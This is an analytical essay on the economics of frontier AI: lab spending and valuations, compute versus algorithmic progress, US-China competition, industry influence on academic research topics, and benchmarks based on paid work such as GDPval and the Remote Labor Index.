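Both companies have promised to spend far more. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and run until 2045. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, and the company has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. By November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion over eight years, Fortune reported. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it receives between 2026 and 2030.

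The price a law firm pays for an AI system reflects work the system already does, whereas a share price, as Land noted, is partly a guess about the future.

In November 2026 OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. For an investor to get a return of 10 per cent a year at that price, the company would have to earn $125 billion a year indefinitely, or about $200 billion a year if the profits started only after five years. OpenAI was losing more than $40 billion a year. In October it put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

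The investors may be rewarding good problem-solving early, or they may be wrong and OpenAI has grown because it was persuasive. Sceptics have had little chance to correct the price, because it is hard to bet against a company whose shares don't trade publicly, and Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026. Blume and Easley's work on incomplete markets showed that optimists can do well when nobody can take the other side of their bets.

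### What if it's a bubble?

Even a bubble could speed up AI development. The makers of a new technology usually keep very little of its value, about 3 per cent according to an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, cited by Stanford HAI. Investors would therefore fund too little research if their expectations were accurate, but they fund more when they expect too much. If they lose their money, the methods, trained engineers and data centres remain, and others can buy the data centres cheaply.

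Some evidence suggests that AI's makers miss out on most of its value. In a 2026 study described by Stanford HAI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average user wanted $125. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, far more than the tools' makers earn in the United States.

How much a bubble leaves behind depends on what people bought with the money. The Lisp machine boom of the 1980s left specialised computers that cheaper workstations had already overtaken. A crash can also frighten funders away for years. Much of Anthropic's $895 billion is in contracts it can't cancel, so if its revenue fell short, the losses could spread to the companies that built data centres for it.

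The argument is a problem for anyone who wants to defend the whole claim, because it supports the view that markets speed up AI only through a mistake by investors that happens to be useful. In Hayek's example, by contrast, tin users save tin because its price accurately reflects its scarcity.

### The strongest model or the cheapest adequate one?

Economists measure price sensitivity as the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. This is hard to work out for AI models, because new versions tend to be both cheaper and better.

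Anthropic's filing shows that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Measured at the old prices, sales grew by about 52 per cent, while the cuts lowered prices by about 3.4 per cent on average. If the cuts had caused all of that growth, each 1 per cent off the price would have raised usage by about 15 per cent, which is hard to believe. Most of the growth must have come from something else, such as better models, new kinds of work or more chips to serve customers.

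Both kinds of buyer clearly exist. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two of its other models, for high-volume jobs such as processing invoices. Its customers want the cheapest model that can do the job. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* also describes a price war between OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. Yet Anthropic increased its revenue twelvefold in a year with some of the most capable models on the market, which it could hardly have done if every buyer wanted the cheapest adequate model. Around 250 customers had each paid it at least $10 million over twelve months. The earlier break-even calculation would predict this split, since mistakes cost far more in some jobs than in others.

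Private users are harder to charge. Only about 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the median user would have given up all AI tools for a month for $11.40, so the high average comes from a minority who value the tools a great deal. OpenAI began showing advertisements to ChatGPT users in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. This is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, but advertisers pay for attention, which a chatbot can hold without solving the user's problem.

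Investors have shown a clearer preference for general-purpose AI. Private AI companies received $344.7 billion in 2025, of which $143.2 billion went to a broad category covering AI models, infrastructure, research and governance. This was far more than any category for a particular industry received. Some of the money went to companies that build data centres, but data centres serve general models too.

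### Better methods or more compute?

The loop also assumes that models' capability comes from compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training a model, has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the very strongest models could be exceptions.

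Kaplan's data on three OpenAI models show how much the training method can matter. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training makes successful approaches more likely.

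Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If a laboratory also triples its compute over a year, the result is equivalent to an 18-fold increase in compute with the previous year's methods. Measured in doublings, better methods account for about 62 per cent of that increase.

Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier figure of about threefold a year for the first stage of training, but estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for the cheapest model that matches an existing level of capability. Matching a level is presumably easier than reaching it first.

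But finding better methods costs money. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $170 million, which is less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Some of the rest goes on serving customers and running experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research depends on both people and chips:

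progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If a laboratory doubles its labour without adding chips for testing ideas, progress rises by only 46 per cent. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more compute for its faster researchers.

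Some of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of public methods and public data from each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models were tiny by industry standards, so the proportions may differ at full scale. Companies can buy data, and the leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest data.

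The loop therefore continues under Kaplan's finding, but more of the money buys capability through research than through ever larger training runs. Kaplan, too, calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so a better model now also helps to build its successor before any customer has paid to use it.

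### American money and Chinese models

America's lead over China in AI capability is small relative to its lead in private investment. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Those figures use public release dates, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap because American laboratories often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

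Part of the explanation is that the investment figures leave out a lot of Chinese money. They don't count the state's guidance funds, which aim both to make a profit and to serve the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investment since 2013 comes to $757.3 billion in the United States and $131.8 billion in China, or nearly 6 to 1. Adding the guidance funds reduces that to about 2.4 to 1, although the periods don't match exactly. The figures also miss what companies spend out of their own profits, such as Alibaba's spending on its models or High-Flyer's on DeepSeek. (They miss Google's spending for the same reason.)

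A second reason is that extra compute brings diminishing returns. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so each doubling adds only about three months.

Chinese laboratories also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called *distillation*, which the Institute for Progress thinks recovers about half of the 13 months. ChinaTalk compares the wider benefit of following to riding in a leading cyclist's slipstream. A laboratory a few months behind can read about methods that have already worked and buy older training data at a fraction of the price. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder. Anthropic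 says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

China is mixed evidence on whether markets matter more than other drivers. With much less private money and a good deal of state money, it has stayed within a year of the frontier. ChinaTalk estimates that it would be only 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans. But the laboratories it has been following are funded by customers and investors, and nobody knows how fast it would move if it had to lead.

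Being followed this closely makes it harder for the American companies to profit from their own advances. A laboratory whose rivals catch up in seven months has about that long to charge a premium for a new model before buyers can get something similar elsewhere. Some of the copying brings in revenue, because a rival that trains its model on Claude's answers may have to pay Anthropic for them.

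## Publication records: how firms shape research topics

Chinese laboratories can follow American ones partly because researchers publish what they find. Those publications also record what people chose to work on, who paid them and whose work they built on, so we can use them to test whether money influences the *research agenda*, meaning the questions, methods and measures of success that researchers choose. If companies can change what outside researchers study, markets influence the development of AI even where nobody is selling anything.

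Companies could influence research topics without telling anyone what to study. They could offer high pay for some skills, which gives students a reason to learn them. They could also supply computing power and data to academics who work on suitable problems, or set the benchmarks on which everybody else compares their systems.

### What counts as a company paper?

A typical study collects thousands of papers, marks those with a link to a company, and compares their topics, methods and citations with those of the rest. The results depend heavily on what counts as a link and which papers go into the sample.

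Companies contributed to a small share of all AI papers but to most of the highly cited ones. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used authors' employers to identify company involvement, and found that companies accounted for only about 10 per cent of organisations' contributions to AI papers on a large public archive. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) counted company funding as well as employers, and looked only at highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Of those published in 2018 and 2019, 79 per cent had a company tie, up from 45 per cent ten years earlier.

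### Hiring

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article about the paper, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, reports that companies also hired eight times as many AI professors as in 2006, while the number of research faculty stayed roughly flat.

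The share of new PhDs going into industry seems to have levelled off since, at least for computing as a whole. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* puts it at 61.4 per cent of those with known jobs in 2025, against 60.4 per cent in 2020. (This covers every branch of computing in a fixed group of 63 departments, so it doesn't mean that the AI figure has fallen from 70 per cent.)

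Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers through American census records. The top 1 per cent of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million more a year than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. By 2019, 68 per cent of the researchers worked in industry, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Some people leave academia before they finish training. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) mentions a student with no professional experience who left a PhD at the University of Chicago for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

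Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, come closest to showing cause and effect. They compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected, because good researchers publish more and also get better job offers. An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Students who want such a job therefore have a reason to write the kind of paper these conferences accept. But the study didn't test whether people changed topics to get these jobs.

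AI researchers who move to top firms publish less afterwards. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate the loss at about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in other areas of computer science. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that their later work also tends to be less novel and have less impact. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, because firms hire researchers when their records look best, and few people keep performing at that level.

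### Did AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues wanted to know whether AI research was settling too early on deep learning. They took AI papers from an archive of 1.84 million scientific papers that ran to August 2020, and used software to sort words that often appear together into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in several ways, one of which multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by how different the two are, and adds up the results:

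diversity = Σ *pᵢ* × *pⱼ* × *dᵢⱼ*

Here *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the shares of research on topics *i* and *j*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them. The distance is larger when the two topics rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has only three topics: computer vision, language and law. The distance between computer vision and language is 0.2, and the distance from law to each of them is 0.8.

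| | Vision | Language | Law | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.16 |
| After | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.11 |

No topic has disappeared, but diversity has dropped by 30 per cent because the unusual one has shrunk.

On this measure, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017, which is weaker evidence of narrowing than the paper's title suggests. Companies' share of AI research almost doubled during the 2010s, so diversity and company involvement grew together for several years.

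In repeated random samples of 1,000 papers, company research was less diverse than everyone else's on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on advertising, recommendation systems and getting the most out of graphics chips, while universities did relatively more on medical scans, epidemics and law. That is roughly what would happen if expected profit influenced research topics.

The difference is less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each published, and estimated the effect of being a company in 18 ways. Only five estimates differ clearly from zero, though all five suggest that companies are narrower. The universities MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations. They also work closely with companies, which may have influenced their research, or companies may prefer partners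 who already share their interests.

Klinger and colleagues feared that the field was committing itself to deep learning, which they saw as flawed, but it went on to produce today's general-purpose systems. Researchers may have crowded into it because it worked. Still, neural networks were out of favour for decades, and nobody knows what the methods neglected since 2012 would have achieved with similar funding.

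### What influential papers value

Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation in 89 per cent and efficiency in 84 per cent. Only 32 per cent mentioned any need in society that the work might serve, and 98 per cent did not mention possible harm.

They argue that these values suit large technology companies, which have the data and computing power to score well on them. That may be true, but the percentages combine papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19, so they don't show whether values changed as company ties grew. Researchers wanted their programs to perform well long before Google hired them. The figure on harm is also out of date, because in 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began to require a statement on wider effects, according to *Ethical Considerations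 and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

In machine learning, a system generalises if it works on examples it hasn't seen before. Even a program that only recognises tumours generalises well if it recognises them in new patients. The 89 per cent for generalisation therefore doesn't support the third link, from reward to generality.

### Do company papers lead the field?

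If other researchers build on company papers, companies could influence the field without writing most of its papers. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others, and that the gap remained after they adjusted for topic and year.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, classified papers by funder instead of employer, using the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share funded by companies rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

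| Papers from 2018 to 2022 | Company funding | Other funding | No funding recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| "High citation impact" | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Average age of work cited (years) | 4.79 | 4.92 | 5.03 |

The median is the most reliable of these comparisons. The "high citation impact" row exaggerates the gap because it shows each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by its number of papers. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count, compared with 893 for a paper with other funding.

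Gnewuch and Ruas also describe company-funded research as insular and biased towards recent work, but both effects are small. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average, and this preference for the same group was stronger in the other two groups. The work they cited was about seven weeks more recent than the work cited by papers with other funding. Funding also explains little of the variation in citations. The reported correlation of 0.133 would normally account for less than 2 per cent of it, not the 13.3 per cent the paper gives.

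Citations are also a rough measure of influence. One heavily cited company paper introduced PyTorch, a free programming toolkit from Meta. A university team that uses PyTorch to study birdsong will cite the paper even if it has no interest in Meta's problems. But free tools can still influence which methods researchers try, because methods that the toolkit handles well are easier to try.

Direct collaboration with companies seems to have little effect on research topics. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) used authors' employers to identify 1,919 papers written jointly by universities and companies, out of 20,549 at two conferences between 2010 and 2023. Academics led most of these joint papers, whose content did not differ significantly from that of other papers. This counts against the idea that company partners pull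 academics towards unusual topics. Companies could still have a broader influence, because the papers would also look alike if the whole field had already moved towards what companies wanted.

### How academics adapt

Papers don't record why researchers chose their topics, so Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics between May 2022 and March 2023 for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*. The academics were in the United States, Britain and Australia, and all belonged to university research networks with "AI" in their branding.

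Some interviewees had changed their research to fit what industry wanted. Others kept their research but changed how they described it, or argued for a broader definition of AI that would include them. One computer scientist joked that funders risked having everybody decide their own work had been AI for the past ten years. Humanities scholars, whose usual grants were shrinking, rebranded themselves as experts in AI ethics because large companies had made the subject respectable to funders. Several interviewees thought the main danger was that companies might lose interest.

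Much of the pressure on academics to work with companies came from governments and universities. National funders wanted research with practical "impact", which often meant a partnership with a company, and universities promoted people who could arrange one. The influence of markets is hard to separate from that of the state, because public money was rewarding academics for pleasing private firms.

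Many interviewees also said they wanted their work to "scale", meaning that people in many fields would use it. Berman and colleagues see this as commercial logic that academics have absorbed, since technology companies make money by selling one product in many places. This is some of the little evidence here that commercial thinking favours generality, but it is not strong. Scientists have always preferred results that apply widely, and people who join an AI network probably care more about industry than most of their colleagues.

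The interviews also reveal a weakness in the studies of research topics. If academics relabel their old work as AI, software that sorts papers by their words will wrongly record a change in research direction.

### A comparison with social media research

Companies influence research on social media even more, because they own most of the data and have an interest in the results. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from seven prominent journals and searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties in 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent of papers gave any sign of one.

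The ties, through company money or cooperation, were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. In research on mental health they were neither, though companies presumably have as much to fear from it.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed researchers' minds or just supported those whose interests already suited the companies. Support alone can shift a field. Suppose 50 researchers study platforms and 50 study users, and each writes one paper a year. If a company funds 20 of those who study users, and each of them can then write two, the field produces 70 papers a year about users and 50 about platforms, although nobody has changed topic. This is market selection applied to researchers, who, like Alchian's travellers, don't have to change course individually for the overall result to change.

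Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compared the public record for journal editors with their CVs. Published acknowledgements and lists of awards showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If the record is similarly incomplete for AI researchers, many papers that Gnewuch and Ruas count as having no funding, or only public funding, had company support.

### Steering, or backing what works?

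Almost all of this evidence is correlational, and companies may be funding research that is already succeeding instead of steering it. Most companies rushed into deep learning only after AlexNet had succeeded, which partly supports this explanation. Company papers may also get more citations because companies hire researchers who are already well cited.

Both explanations are probably partly true. An approach's success attracts companies, whose hiring, tools and computing power then make it easier for the next student to choose. A proper test would check whether research topics diverged between researchers who narrowly won a company grant and those who narrowly missed one. Miserocchi and colleagues did something similar for jobs. Until somebody does it for topics, the evidence that companies steer academic AI research is only suggestive, although there is strong evidence that they hire many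 of its best people.

Even clear proof that firms steer academics' research topics would not show how much this matters. Thompson told Eastwood that in drug research, universities can look for new targets at a reasonable cost while companies run the expensive trials. AI research is harder to divide this way because improving a large model means working with the whole model, which few universities can afford. If companies build the leading systems themselves, academics' choice of topics may have less effect on those systems than it once did.

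### The research that nobody publishes

Companies also keep many of their results to themselves. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the decline in company-funded papers after 2020 reflects a move from conferences to preprints and companies' own websites. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-4 report itself. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that joint papers also became less common after 2020–21, which fits this pattern. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who join companies publish less but patent more.

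This makes company research harder to study just as it becomes more important. Klinger and colleagues expected companies to hold back mostly applied work, which would make their research as a whole even narrower than the part they publish. But a company in a close race has most reason to hide a new method that works, so the hidden research could also be more original. Outsiders can't check which is true. None of these samples of AI papers extends past 2023, so they miss the years in which AI companies grew fastest. More recent evidence about what the leading laboratories work on comes mainly from the laboratories themselves, which decide what to release.

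## Reports from laboratories: what firms choose to build and measure

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to ChatGPT. The newspaper had spoken to ten current and former employees, whose accounts also appear in The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. If they are right, competition for customers affects which ideas a leading laboratory tests, long before those ideas could become products.

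### Who gets the computing power?

Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits" for their projects. Several people close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to find out whether an idea worked. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected. In December 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests. One former employee said that the race to have the best model every quarter often forces a company to stick to what it knows.

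Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left the company in January 2026. He wanted to study continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said the leadership refused his requests for more staff and compute. But the dispute was also scientific, and a laboratory with no customers would have had to settle it too. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of language model was more promising.

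OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the employees' account. He said long-term research still took "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of bottom-up projects.

Both sides could be right, depending on what counts as long-term. Suppose a laboratory gives 40 per cent of its compute to long-term research on language models and 20 per cent to all other long-term research. If it changes the split to 55 and 5, the total is still 60 per cent and a statement like Chen's stays true, but researchers outside language models lose three-quarters of their compute. Chen presumably knows the totals, but he can choose the categories. The employees know whose requests were refused but probably not where all the compute went, and people who lost an argument have more reason to talk to a reporter. Neither side gave a breakdown by project, which would be needed to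 settle the matter.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* describes Tworek's own explanation, which he gave in a podcast interview. He thinks the major laboratories are all refining the same design, the transformer, and selling products that most users can't tell apart, so they must constantly look strong to keep users and justify what they spend on chips. He also thinks researchers earn so much that they avoid risky projects that might cost them their jobs. If he is right, the high salaries that draw people into AI research also make them more cautious.

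But Tworek also admires Anthropic, which he says has done remarkable things with less compute by concentrating on coding, one of the most profitable uses of AI. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, disagrees with Tworek about what is missing. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argues that transformers, large-scale training and reasoning are the essential ingredients of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If McGrew is right, OpenAI gave up little by neglecting the alternatives. Tworek thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2029, so he doesn't seem to expect the neglect to delay it for long.

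### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI launched Sora as an app in September 2025, and monthly downloads peaked at more than 3.3 million in November. By February they had fallen by nearly 66 per cent, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Abruptly Terminates Sora App and API* (2026). Quartz cites a report that the app used about $1 million of computing a day. Over a year, that would be only about a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on serving customers in 2025, but OpenAI was short of chips and could use the ones running Sora for customers who paid more.

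In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The week before, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) explains that coding is attractive because millions of software developers and their employers will pay for tools that save them time.

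Market selection ended the app without a bankruptcy, as customers lost interest and managers gave the chips to another product before anyone forced them to. Legal concerns also played a part. Users had made unauthorised videos of public figures, celebrity estates had complained, and Axios points out that closing the app removed a source of legal risk before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the Sora team would keep studying how to simulate the physical world, to help with robotics, after the company closed the video app (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). But Bill Peebles, who had run Sora, left in April and wrote that such research needs protection from a company's main product priorities. Kevin Weil, who led a group that built AI tools for scientists, announced his departure on the same day, and OpenAI merged the group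 into its model and product teams.

Some investors doubt that OpenAI needs the best model. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in start-ups, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's real advantage is the hundreds of millions of people who already use ChatGPT. If habit keeps them there, a company can earn money without solving problems better than its rivals. OpenAI doesn't seem to have relied on this, since it moved towards business customers, who probably compare products more carefully.

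### Paid work as a measure of progress

Laboratories used to measure their models mainly with exam questions. By 2024 the leading models were close to top marks on several of these tests, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere introduced tests based on paid work.

| Test | Tasks | What the score counts | Best score at launch |
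|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Over 1,400 freelance software jobs worth $1 million | The price of the jobs a model completes | About $400,000 |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, averaging 7 hours of work | How often experts rate a model's work as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, averaging 29 hours of work | The share of projects done at least as well as a professional did them | 2.5% |

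OpenAI built SWE-Lancer from jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025) reports that the jobs paid from $50 for fixing a bug to $32,000 for a complex new feature. A model that builds the feature therefore earns as much as one that fixes 640 of the $50 bugs.

However, a test can put prices on its tasks and still be unrealistic. Noever and McKee built their own version by turning job advertisements into 1,115 short, clearly specified problems that a computer could mark. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, "earned" $1.52 million out of roughly $1.6 million. The best model on SWE-Lancer, which used real jobs, earned only 40 per cent of the money available. Much of the difficulty of paid work seems to come from things Noever and McKee removed, such as vague instructions and complicated surroundings.

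*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which Tworek co-wrote, starts with the sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the largest total wages, as long as people do most of the work on a computer. Total wages are the average wage multiplied by the number of workers, so the selection combines the two forces in the theory of directed technical change, price and market size. A laboratory that tries to raise its GDPval score is therefore working on roughly what the theory predicts would be profitable. On 220 of the tasks, experts compared work by models and people without being told which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, an awkward result for OpenAI that makes its test more believable.

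GDPval covers a wide range of occupations, but a newer test, GDPx, deliberately leaves some of them out. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that the strongest models are already too expensive for many tasks, so a test of those models should cover only fields where they are worth the money. GDPx includes chip design, law and quantitative trading, but not government or real estate. A laboratory that followed GDPx instead of GDPval would build for the buyers with the most valuable problems rather than for the largest wage bills.

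The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the original instructions and files. They gave those instructions and files to AI agents, and trained reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and audio, which people do on computers but with little coding.

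The best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. Better models explain only part of the rise. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that for the July tests the testers had added a second agent, which played a demanding client and sent faulty work back, and had raised the spending limit to $150 per project for Anthropic's Fable 5, against $50 for the other models.

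Those limits allow a rough comparison with what people charge. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable one would have cost about $930, because roughly five in six attempts failed. Freelancers charged $633 on average, and the median project cost $200. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, each acceptable project would cost about $363 for the same spending per attempt, which is below the freelancers' average but above their median. A client would also have to pay somebody to find the failures. An AI reviewer couldn't do it, because The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that automatic judges gave one model nearly three times the score it deserved.

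Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to clients and projects whose results take time to judge. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, while employees often have to work out what the task is. Both tests therefore measure performance on the paid work that is easiest to delegate.

By November 2026 OpenAI was also advertising the price of results. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The comparison used Fable's most expensive setting, so it probably exaggerates the difference, but buyers would want this sort of comparison.

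### Does a focus on coding lead away from generality?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies once set out to build general intelligence but now concentrate on coding and AI research. Coding sells well and helps a laboratory build its next model. Some people in the industry hope that once AI can do AI research, it will quickly learn everything else. If they are right, the narrow focus is a fast route to a general-purpose system.

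Reed doubts it, because models mostly get good at what they are trained to do. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself, so a model trained on millions of programs has learned from examples of the job being done. For most other jobs, the internet holds only descriptions and advice. A model trained on advice about a board game can write plausible advice and still lose the game. Better learning methods don't help if nobody has recorded how people do the work.

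Simulations may not fill the gap either, because a laboratory can't tell whether they match reality. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful when people make it their target. Drawing on Hayek, Reed adds that what customers want becomes known only when they choose, so a model cannot learn it inside a data centre. On this view, AI companies need customers for information as well as money, which would make markets more important to AI than if they were only a source of funding.

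The evidence since then is mixed. TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 got better at controlling robots, even in tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. The model scored 64.9 per cent on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most systems built specifically for robots. These results are hard to explain if models get good only at tasks they are trained on. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index also count against Reed's view, because many of the index's projects don't involve code, although laboratories may have trained their models on similar work.

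AI has not taken over AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. One model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education) describes a study of 936 papers by AI agents. Of these, 20 per cent introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of human papers, though the agents' papers were more rigorous.

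OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Their ability therefore varies widely even within the work that laboratories most want to automate. A company has little reason to invent a figure as low as 25 per cent, so this report is more useful than most launch announcements. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has released less detail of this kind.

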